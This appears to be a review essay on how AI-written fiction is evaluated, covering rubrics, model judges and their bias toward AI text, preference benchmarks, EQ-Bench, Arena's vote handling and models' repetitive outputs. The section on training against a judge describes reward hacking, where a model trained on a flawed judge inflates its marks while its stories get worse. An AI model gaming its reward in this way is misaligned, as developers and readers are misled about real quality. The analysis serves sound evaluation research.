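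The twelve criteria may also be less separate than they look. Across the stories, marks for culture, emotion and philosophy correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.68. When a version of Claude marked 30 of the stories, its marks correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.64 to 0.81. So a story's mark for emotion predicted its mark for philosophy nearly as well as a second judge's mark did. Good stories may be good in several ways at once, but a judge who likes a story may also mark it up on everything.

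One of Wang and Zhou's examples shows the problem with adding up marks. They argue that complex emotion and access to characters' inner lives are different criteria, because Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" scores high on the first and close to zero on the second. The story is almost entirely a couple's conversation, and readers have to infer what each person feels. A rewrite that spelled out their thoughts could get a higher mark for inner life, and perhaps a higher total, while destroying what makes the story work.

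### Passing a criterion from one model to another

Even a sensible criterion is of little use if different judges understand it differently. Spangher and colleagues tested how well written criteria survive being passed between language models. The experiment works like this:

1. One model, the transmitter, gets a written criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and answers yes or no for a set of jokes.
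2. Another model, the receiver, sees the jokes and the answers but not the criterion, and writes a rule that would produce those answers.
3. The transmitter applies the original criterion and the receiver's rule to jokes that the receiver hasn't seen.
4. The researchers measure how closely the two new sets of answers correspond.

They compare the answers rather than the wording because a receiver can write a rule that sounds right without being able to apply it to new jokes.

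The main measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one set of answers reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose that half of the original answers are yes, and that the receiver's rule gives the same answer on a proportion p of the jokes, with its errors evenly divided between yes and no. The mutual information in bits is then

I = 1 + p log2(p) + (1 - p) log2(1 - p)

A perfect rule scores 1 bit, one that matches 80% of the answers scores 0.28, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A rule that got every answer wrong would also score 1 bit, so Spangher and colleagues checked accuracy as well.

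For comparison, they included simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They then ran the experiment with pairs drawn from 14 models of different sizes. For each of 1,270 criteria, they plotted recovery against the models' general ability and compared the curve with how well the three best models conveyed the simple rules.

| As models become more capable, recovery | Criteria | Example |
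|---|---|---|
| reaches the level of the simple rules | 321 | Joke ends with surprise |
| is still rising | 884 | Coherence of a story's invented world |
| levels off below the simple rules | 65 | Comic voice |

The criteria that transmitted well were often about one part of a text, such as a punchline. Those still rising were more often about the structure of a whole text, and may reach the level of the simple rules with better models. Criteria that levelled off often depended on who wrote the text and for whom, as with a community's in-jokes. For these 65 criteria, giving the receiver 90 labelled examples instead of 30 made no difference, and even the much more capable GPT-5.6 remained below the level of the simple rules.

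People often do better than models on these difficult criteria. Spangher and colleagues found published figures on human agreement for 37 of the 65, and agreement was at least moderate (a coefficient of 0.40 or more) for 28 of those 37, or 76%. For example, trained coders who marked parody in television scenes had an alpha of 0.82. The rest of the 65 had no study to compare with, so the 76% doesn't describe all the criteria that models find hard.

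This doesn't prove that people recognise a comic voice in a way that words can't convey. Some participants in those studies had training, and all could draw on knowledge from outside the text. If a comic voice is a persona that a comedian keeps up for years, a single joke may show too little of it for the receiver to work out the rule.

Models can also convey a criterion well when people disagree about it. Among the criteria that models conveyed well or were getting better at, 679 had figures on human agreement, and people agreed poorly on 53% of them, including how funny a text is. Two models can therefore share a rule for funniness that few people would recognise. Recovery will still be excellent even if the shared rule is wrong, such as one that labels every long joke funny.

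The amounts recovered can also be small. In a check on 55 of the criteria, average recovery was 0.052 bits, about what a rule would score if it matched 63% of answers that were evenly split. Some of the 65 might belong in another group, because 163 of the 1,270 criteria had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group when the researchers resampled the data.

Benchmark designers should check each criterion against people's answers before relying on it. Two model judges are more likely to differ in how they apply "strong comic voice" than "ends with a surprise", even though both criteria look equally clear on the page.

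### Faults and reasons

Rubrics are most dependable for finding faults. If a detective names the killer two chapters before finding out who it is, a grader asked to check consistency can catch the mistake, and anyone can confirm it by rereading. This fits Sibley's point that plain features can rule out a quality but can't guarantee it. A benchmark could use a rubric to reject broken stories and then have readers compare the rest. It would still need to allow exceptions, because an author may deliberately have an unreliable narrator contradict himself.

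Rubrics also make judges give reasons, which are useful even when they don't prove anything. Sibley describes how critics support their judgements by pointing to details, making comparisons, trying one metaphor after another and repeating themselves until the other person sees what they see. In Bruegel's painting of the fall of Icarus, a critic might point out how small Icarus is, and that the ploughman in the foreground keeps working without noticing him. A judge who has to quote the passage behind each mark helps other readers in the same way, because they can look at the passage and decide whether they agree.

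If one judge gives a story an overall mark of 4 and another gives it 8, nobody can tell why. Separate answers on each criterion might show that the judges disagree only about the ending. They can then reread the last page to find out whether one of them missed a clue or they just like different endings.

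## Computed measures and model judges

At least two people must read a story to find out that they disagree only about its ending. To avoid this reading, developers often use a formula or a model judge and hope that its scores match what people would have said.

### Formulas for creativity

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested formulas and a model judge on 200 short stories. Reddit users wrote 100 of them from story ideas that others had posted on a forum. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote 20 each from other ideas on the same forum. Then 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and originality, without knowing where the stories came from.

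One of the formulas was the Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text already exists on the web:

1. Search a collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens of web text (tokens are words or parts of words) for every run of five or more words in the story.
2. Work out what proportion of the story's words are not in any run found there.
3. Do the same for runs of at least six words, seven words and so on, up to twelve.
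4. Add up the eight proportions, which gives a score from 0 to 8.

The index can detect copying and stock phrases, but a nonsense story can score as high as a brilliant one. "It was a dark and stormy night" is all over the web, so a story that contains it scores slightly lower. "Nine damp ladders apologised to the moon's accountant" probably isn't on the web, and a whole story of such sentences would score close to 8. The index's correlation with people's ratings of creativity was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 200 stories. Its correlation with ratings of the other ten qualities was no higher than 0.11.

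Another formula, perplexity, measures how badly a language model predicts the next word in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Researchers sometimes use it to measure surprise, but people gave slightly lower ratings to stories with higher perplexity (a correlation of -0.23 for how well the story achieved its aim). A text can be hard to predict because it is inventive or because it is incoherent. The highest positive correlation for any of the seven computed scores was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and how richly developed people found the story.

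Each story had only about 2.2 ratings on average, so the ratings were noisy. If two raters' marks have a correlation of 0.25, as in the earlier examples, then with so few raters even a perfect measure of shared taste could reach a correlation of only about 0.65, which is still far above 0.07.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, got better results from formulas by using them for narrower tasks. They measured three qualities separately in 200 Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. For example, they estimated a text's elaboration from the variety of its vocabulary. Their formulas matched human ratings about as well as the best model judge did, at much lower cost. But they had defined elaboration partly as richness of vocabulary, which made a count of different words more likely to match the human ratings. They didn't offer a formula for how attractive or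 moving a text was.

### A judge that gives full marks

Tutone and colleagues' model judge was Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. It read each story afresh for each of the 11 qualities, so that a high mark for fluency couldn't influence the mark for originality. The table shows some of the average marks:

| | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
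|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People found little difference between the two sets. They rated the AI stories reliably higher only for authenticity and elaboration (elaboration isn't in the table). The judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story 5 for creativity, so a leaderboard based on these creativity scores would have five models tied for first place.

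Tutone and colleagues call this a strong bias towards AI text. The creativity marks are poor evidence for it, because the judge's gap of 0.10 is no larger than the people's gap of 0.11. The judge's gap is statistically reliable only because its marks hardly vary. The bias is much clearer for fluency, where the judge's gap is 0.57 and the people's is 0.19.

The translations may have affected the comparison too. Raters could read each story in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading a model's prose. Translation could have hidden differences in style that the judge would detect in the original English.

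The judge also did poorly when it only had to rank the human stories. Tutone and colleagues compared its ranking with people's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no ties, the judge and the people put about 62% of pairs in the same order for creativity and about 50% for surprise. The highest tau was 0.31, for elaboration, which depends partly on how much detail a story contains.

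The Persian study found a similar pattern with seven model judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On human-written texts, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at an average of 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. Showing a judge some scored examples didn't help, and neither majority votes nor debates between models consistently improved the results. Some of the shortfall may be due to disagreement among the human raters about what is attractive, which would give a judge a less consistent standard to match.

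### Why judges favour AI text

Llama hadn't written any of the stories it graded, so the usual name for this bias, self-preference, doesn't fit. It seems to have favored something the other models' writing had in common.

Predictability may help explain why model judges favour AI-written stories. Tutone and colleagues measured how easily the judge could predict the next word in each story. On all 11 qualities, the judge tended to give lower marks to stories that were harder to predict, and the relationship was stronger for originality and novelty than for surprise. Language models write by choosing likely words, so a judge that gives predictable stories higher marks will tend to favour their writing. The correlation doesn't prove that predictability caused the higher marks, since AI stories may be both more predictable and better in some other way that the judge detected.

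Llama was also the only judge in the study. Tutone and colleagues note that other companies' models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, may have the bias to a different degree.

How much the bias matters depends on what the judge is comparing. If a judge adds half a mark to every AI story, the models on a leaderboard stay in the same order, but a human writer will score half a mark too low relative to them. If the judge adds the half mark only to stories from its own developer's models, the order of the models can change too. A bias toward predictable prose is harder to correct, because the bonus varies from story to story and is smaller for models that write less predictably.

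### Why two benchmarks disagree about judges

Two benchmarks test whether judges, given a pair of texts, choose the one that people preferred. On one, the best model judge is right 73% of the time. On the other, judges are right 53.9% of the time, not much better than guessing.

The first comes from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,480 pairs of stories from the Reddit forum that Tutone and colleagues also used. It counts the story with more votes in each pair as the right answer. Votes on Reddit depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least ten votes and dropped pairs where the totals were close. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that it couldn't have won by being online for longer. Winners were still longer than losers in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length gave no advantage.

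Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, the highest of ten judges. Reward models that the researchers trained on 43,827 older pairs from the forum reached 78%.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the second benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems to product reviews. The researchers first removed texts with factual errors, bad grammar or obvious departures from the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair went into the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores were at least a point apart. The benchmark has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese. Fourteen model judges averaged 53.9% accuracy, and four standard reward models averaged 52.7%.

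Part of the gap comes from comparing the best judge on one benchmark with the average judge on the other. A fairer comparison uses only the English pairs:

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English |
|---|---|---|
| Best model judge | 73% | 69% |
| Average model judge | 67% | 55% |

The reward models aren't comparable either. LitBench tested models trained on votes from the same forum, while WritingPreferenceBench tested four existing models, one of which was built for mathematics.

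The remaining gap probably has a lot to do with the ground truth. A Reddit vote total combines many readers' reactions and reflects anything that affected their votes, including a good joke or a story that was hard to follow. If 40% of pairs had a difference any judge could spot, a judge that guessed on all the others would still score 70%. WritingPreferenceBench removes many of these easy cases. But plain mistakes can't account for most of LitBench's results. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found losing stories were more often dry or confusing than ungrammatical, and winners often had a twist or a clever punchline.

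The annotators also valued different things than Reddit voters do. In a typical English pair, they gave one text 3 and the other 2, so the judge had to tell creative writing from writing that was competent but predictable. A judge that mistakes predictable prose for original prose, as Llama seems to have done, would often choose the wrong text. This might explain why a few judges did slightly worse than guessing, including Qwen-3-235B, which got 46% of the English pairs right.

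A judge's accuracy also depends on whether people or models wrote the texts. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Their reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 people said which of the two they preferred. People chose the story the reward model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 73% on stories written by people, did no better than chance on these pairs.

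So Claude did about as badly on AI stories rated by crowd workers as the average judge did on AI texts rated by trained annotators. This suggests much of the gap between the benchmarks comes from who wrote the texts. The evidence is limited, because there were only 40 prompts and the reward model had chosen the pairs. The reward model's 57% is not as weak as it looks, since the noise ceiling stops any single ranking from matching every reader. Still, it was comparing the stories it had scored highest and lowest out of 64, which should have been easy.

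### Problems with WritingPreferenceBench

Ying and colleagues claim that reward models do far better if they write out their reasoning before choosing, but the 81.8% accuracy they report for such models is one model's score in English. The three reasoning reward models they tested scored 56.8%, 62.5% and 81.8% in English, an average of 67%, and averaged 62% in Chinese. Among the general model judges, those that reason at length did no better than the others. On LitBench, Fein and colleagues found that adding written reasoning lowered a reward model's accuracy from 78% to 72%. Reasoning alone is therefore unlikely to explain the one model's high score.

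The 81.8% score still shows that the annotators' choices follow a pattern a model can predict. If the labels had been mostly noise, no model could have scored so high.

That pattern could include length. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but in English the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The preferred texts also vary about three times as much in length (a standard deviation of 1,802 words against 593). The medians are closer, at 962 and 792 words, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the difference in averages. Ying and colleagues treat the wider spread as a sign of creativity, on the grounds that formulaic writing varies less in length than good writing. That may be true, but a reward model that gives longer texts higher scores would also do better on these pairs. Testing a rule that always picks the longer text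 would show how much length alone could help.

There also seems to be an error in the results. The English scores for the mathematics reward model and for Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model nearly four times its size, are identical in seven of the eight genres. In the eighth they are 48.0% and 49.0%. Two unrelated models would hardly ever match so closely, so one row is probably a faulty copy of the other. Both rows average 46.8%, the lowest in the group. The other two standard reward models average 58% in English.

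Ying and colleagues also report that some models do very well in one genre and very badly in another. Among the reward models, scores for Chinese poetry range from 18.2% to 90%. But nearly all of these scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs, and 18.2% is 2 out of 11. Random guessing would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time, so with this many models and genres, we should expect a few such results by chance.

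### Judges and advertising professionals

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared model judges with people who work in advertising. The researchers work at Springboards.ai, which makes AI tools for the industry. Sixteen models wrote ideas for 100 brands, and 678 professionals made 11,012 comparisons between pairs of ideas without knowing which models had written them. The tasks were insights of under ten words, and campaign ideas and "wild ideas" of under 50 words each.

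GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a change of mind counted as a tie. Bhat and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, one of which they adapted from EQ-Bench. For each combination of judge, task and instructions, they compared the judge's ranking of the 16 models with the professionals' ranking. The 27 correlations ran from 0.04 to 0.63. These are the ones for the EQ-Bench instructions:

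| Task | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Wild ideas | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Insights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

All three model judges often ranked OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals ranked it near the middle. Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges can't replace professionals and are at best a coarse filter.

The conclusion may be right, but these correlations are weaker evidence for it than they look, because the professionals barely separated the models. Over all tasks, the best model would beat the worst only 61% of the time. Within one task, the gap between top and bottom was rarely more than 0.3 on the benchmark's scale, which means the top model would win 57% of the time. Each model appeared in about 460 comparisons per task. With so few, the top and bottom of 16 equally good models would typically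 end up about 0.33 apart by luck. The professionals' ranking for a single task could therefore be mostly chance, in which case even an excellent judge couldn't match it closely. All 27 correlations are positive, so there was probably some real difference for the judges to find.

*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing ratings of individual business and environmental ideas. Three trained people and six models rated 1,103 ideas. The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the people's, and the correlations for single models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. That is much better than Llama's performance on stories, though a practical suggestion for saving water may be easier to judge than a piece of fiction.

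Lyu and colleagues also asked the models how important 26 different standards were for judging creativity. Each model answered so consistently that a statistical procedure could sort the answers by model without error. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast rated 20 of the standards as important, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated 11 as important. The models that rated more standards as important agreed better with people, although six models are too few to establish a rule. Changing a benchmark's judge can therefore change the standards used to judge creativity.

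When Lyu and colleagues added details about things like brand and fashion to descriptions of products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, people's creativity ratings changed, but none of the models' ratings changed much. This would be a fault in a judge used to predict customers' reactions, but not in a competition that hides entrants' names to keep them from influencing the results.

### EQ-Bench and its critics

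EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard uses a model judge for all its scoring. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* describes the method. Each model answers 32 prompts three times, for 96 pieces. The prompts cover things that are hard for models, such as humour, romance and keeping track of where characters are. The judge marks each piece against a rubric, then compares pieces from different models in pairs, and the comparisons produce an Elo score.

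Surge AI argues that this judge has bad taste. The company sells human ratings and runs the rival leaderboard Hemingway-bench, so it gains if developers stop trusting automatic judges.

Surge AI's main example is a request for a short story in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown about going from high school to college. One response came from the model then ranked second on EQ-Bench. A professional writer counted four metaphors in its first five sentences, called it "excessive to the point of parody", and preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash. The other writers who compared the two agreed, but EQ-Bench's judge chose the story with the metaphors.

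EQ-Bench has safeguards against this kind of writing. Its judge compares two texts on separate criteria, including avoiding clichés, verbosity and "poetic overload", and gives the text it prefers up to five plus signs on each. In this case, the judge gave the plainer story one plus for avoiding verbosity and two for avoiding poetic overload, but it gave the metaphor-heavy story 28 pluses across the other seven criteria, including originality, atmosphere and even avoiding clichés. A separate criterion for overwriting has little effect if the same overwriting earns pluses on the other criteria.

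In another of Surge AI's examples, a woman wanted help with a text message to her partner. The judge preferred the response with clear organisation and transitions, and gave it four pluses for world and atmosphere. The rubric was a poor fit for this request because a text message doesn't need an atmosphere. However, EQ-Bench sets creative writing tasks, and this request wasn't one of that kind.

Surge AI also reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", compared with the 50% expected from guessing. "As little as" suggests that 43% is the lowest of several figures, but the company doesn't give the others or the number of comparisons. If there were 100 comparisons, guessing would produce 43 or fewer agreements about 10% of the time. The figure is consistent with scoring that is no better than guessing for these requests, but it is weak evidence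 for Surge AI's stronger claim that EQ-Bench scores often go down as the writing improves.

Bhat and colleagues' results count against that stronger claim. The instructions they adapted from EQ-Bench discourage needless metaphor and showy words, and all nine correlations with professionals' judgments were positive. They averaged 0.37, against 0.35 and 0.31 for the other two sets of instructions. However, the campaign ideas were 50 words long, which leaves little room for piled-up metaphors, so the judge may do worse on stories.

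### Training against a judge

A judge with a small fault can be good enough for a leaderboard and still be dangerous to train on. Suppose readers enjoy a story more with one or two metaphors on a page but get tired of them after that, while the judge adds a mark for every metaphor:

| Metaphors per page | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' mark | 5 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
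| Judge's mark | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

If existing stories have no more than two metaphors a page, the judge ranks them exactly as readers do, so testing it on those stories would reveal no fault. A developer then trains a model to get higher marks from the judge. The model first learns to use two metaphors a page, which pleases readers. But using more earns still higher marks, so the model goes on to use five, and the judge gives full marks to stories that readers can't stand. Researchers call this reward hacking, although the model need not intend to cheat.

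Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, show this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model they trained to write better fiction. With a fixed rubric, the marks rose almost to the maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve according to another judge, GPT-5.2. The model's writing also became less varied and repeated phrases more often, and a few stories included words from other languages.

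They also trained separate models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. The models kept improving on their own criterion for all 200 training steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

Motwani and colleagues change the reward before the model can exploit it. The model writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so the judge still has to choose between stories that would all get full marks if scored separately. After 100 steps the researchers add a second criterion, then another, until there are 13. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the older ones share the other half.

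With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the resulting model beat the original in 74% of comparisons. A model trained on marks from the fixed rubric won 57.5%. Most of the improvement seems to come from using comparisons instead of marks, since comparisons on a fixed rubric reached 70%. Results ranged from 74% to 81% depending on the order of the criteria.

Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons between the trained model and the original, and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 71% of the pairs, a kappa of about 0.53. This agreement is high for fiction, probably because a model with 4 billion parameters has plenty of room for obvious improvement. Training on a model's own judgements can therefore produce stories that people prefer. But the annotators compared the new model only with the original, so we can't conclude that people prefer the new method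 to a fixed rubric.

EQ-Bench's results for the same models were more confusing. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model's Elo score rose by 577 points, which by the usual formula would mean winning 97% of comparisons with the original. It actually won 69%. EQ-Bench's judge also grades how strongly it prefers each text, and if those grades affect the Elo score, the usual formula won't apply. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the trained model won 59% of comparisons, but its average rubric mark fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0 out of 100. Claude's comparisons and marks could therefore have led a developer to opposite decisions about whether to keep the trained model.

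## Combining different tastes into one ranking

Like Claude's marks and comparisons, people's judgements can conflict, even if every reader is careful and consistent. The ranking depends on how someone combines those judgements.

### Three readers and no winner

Suppose three readers rank three stories:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | A | B | C |
| Reader 2 | B | C | A |
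| Reader 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each story wins one comparison and loses the other, so the majority has no favourite. The French mathematician Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

Elo ratings can't represent a cycle, because A can't be above B, B above C and C above A on one scale. Each story has won three of its six votes, so the best-fitting ratings are equal and predict a 50:50 split for every pair, but the real split is 67:33. Three readers who chose by tossing coins could easily produce the same ratings. Removing story C puts A 120 points ahead of B, even though no reader has changed their mind.

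A different formula wouldn't solve this. Suppose a method must put A above B whenever everyone does, and must decide between A and B only by how people rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, the only such method that always produces a group ranking is to copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's. Cycles become less likely as readers agree more, so they are a bigger worry for jokes than for faces.

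### A story that half the readers love

Averaging marks can hide a divided audience. Suppose half of the readers give one story 5 out of 5 and the other half give it 1, while everyone gives a second story 3.2. The second story wins on average, 3.2 to 3.0. In a direct comparison, half of the readers choose each story, so the stories tie. If the ranking counts only 5s, the first story wins.

The two usual methods, voting and averaging, can produce opposite winners. If 52% of readers love the divisive story, it wins the vote but has the lower average rating, 3.08. The averages would be equal if 55% loved it.

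Which result matters depends on what the organisers are choosing. A teacher who has to read one story to the whole class might reasonably pick the rival to avoid boring half the children. A website can offer both stories and let people choose, so half its readers get a story they rate 5 and the other half get one they rate 3.2. The average is 4.1, higher than either story could achieve alone.

### How Arena collects and corrects votes

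A visitor to Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, types a request and gets answers from two models. The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

Arena doesn't count every vote. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, limits on repeated prompts remove about 10% of votes, and Arena discards conversations in which users try to identify the model. Since September 2025, it has also discarded votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns because it considers those votes arbitrary. The announcement doesn't explain how the filter distinguishes random clicking from unusual taste.

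Arena also corrects for some features of the answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the length of the two answers, and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists, to the formula that predicts votes. With length alone, and in Elo points, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-(R_A - R_B + c × z)/400))

Here z is the difference in length divided by the total length of both answers, and c is the advantage that length gives. The computer estimates c and the ratings together from the votes. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words matter much more in a short answer than in a long one.

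For example, if model A typically writes 600 words and model B writes 200, z is 400/800, or 0.5. Suppose c is 100 and A wins 60% of the votes, which is a lead of 70 points. Under the formula, length accounts for 50 of those points, so if the answers were equally long, A would lead by 20 points and win 53% of the votes.

When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the correction, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect. They acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that longer answers may also be better, in which case the correction removes some credit for real quality.

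That problem is worse in fiction. A model might write longer stories because it pads them or because it develops its characters, and the formula treats both as an effect of length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer is. Correcting for cheerfulness makes sense for a tax question, because it doesn't make the answer more accurate, but a story's mood is part of the story. Style also affects votes differently depending on the task, which is why Arena stopped correcting its search leaderboard by default in August 2025. A correction estimated from all kinds of requests may therefore be wrong for poems.

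### Entering many models and publishing one

Developers can also raise a score by choosing which version of a model to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million Arena contests and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

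Picking the highest of many scores gives an inflated result even if all the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so luck would often produce a gap that large. With that margin, the highest of 27 identical entries would on average be about 22 points too high. That would raise a predicted win rate from 50% to 53%, which is enough to matter at the top of a leaderboard.

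The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent results for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and a gain of about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, explains that this estimate assumes identical versions.

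Arena's estimate is reasonable for the effect of luck alone, which a rough calculation puts at 14 points. But developers don't usually test identical versions. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, the scores were 38 points apart, slightly more than luck would normally explain. If versions really differ, testing many of them helps a developer find the one that Arena's voters like most, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

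Arena doesn't regard this as a fault. The Decoder quotes the site's operators as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is fair if the aim is to please Arena's voters, but someone with different tastes gains nothing from the extra tuning, and a developer that tested only one version will rank lower than it otherwise would. In the case of Llama 4, for example, Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was customised for human preference. Arena promised to add the version Meta had released to the public.

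Singh and colleagues also found large differences in access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts on the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they trained a model with more Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes. The experiment therefore shows that Arena's data helps with that judge, but not how many human votes the training would win.

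Arena has changed some of this. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. But if a model was tested anonymously before its release, its score now counts as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and gives more weight to contests between rarely shown models. These changes deal with luck and some of the unequal treatment. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score, which would show how many attempts it took to get a winning model, but Arena hasn't agreed.

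### One good story a thousand times

Even a perfectly fair vote doesn't measure variety if voters judge one story at a time. Suppose a model answers every request for a story with the same charming one about a lighthouse keeper, changing only the names. Each voter sees it once and likes it, so the model does well, but a parent who uses the model every night will soon tire of the story.

Variety also helps someone who only wants one story, because they can ask for several and keep the best. Suppose model S always writes the same story, which a reader marks 7. Model V writes a different story each time, and the reader's marks average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1. S wins most single comparisons. But if the reader asks each model for four stories, the best from V will get about 7.5 on average, compared with 7 for S.

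Gwern argues that existing benchmarks don't measure or penalize this kind of repetition, because they evaluate each sample in isolation. He thinks developers could fix much of it if they cared to, and he doesn't blame any deep limit of the technology. He also thinks they would be more likely to care if a benchmark made repetitive models look bad.

### How similar models' answers are

The best-known measurement of repetition is by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, and had models answer 100 of them 50 times each. They then scored the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82.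 Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

In the paper's main example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. Their answers formed two visible groups, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, to a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (some answers offered several metaphors). The answers therefore had one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones, rather than two groups. Jiang and colleagues had shared answers from 43 older models, and 90.2% of those used a river while only 3.3% used weaving.

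Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced some of the least varied answers, so it exaggerates how repetitive models are in general. Their more important criticism is of the comparison that makes a similarity of 0.8 look extreme. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, though they describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two answers to the same request, however, share a subject and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8.

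That doesn't explain all the repetition, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. It does mean that similarity scores overstate the repetition. A count of ideas is easier to interpret, and a river in four out of five answers is a lot of repetition.

People have also described time as a river for thousands of years, and neither study compared the models with people, so it is unclear whether 15 models are more repetitive than 15 people would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with human writers but left out the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. The models are probably still more repetitive than a reader wants, since a reader may ask the same model more than once.

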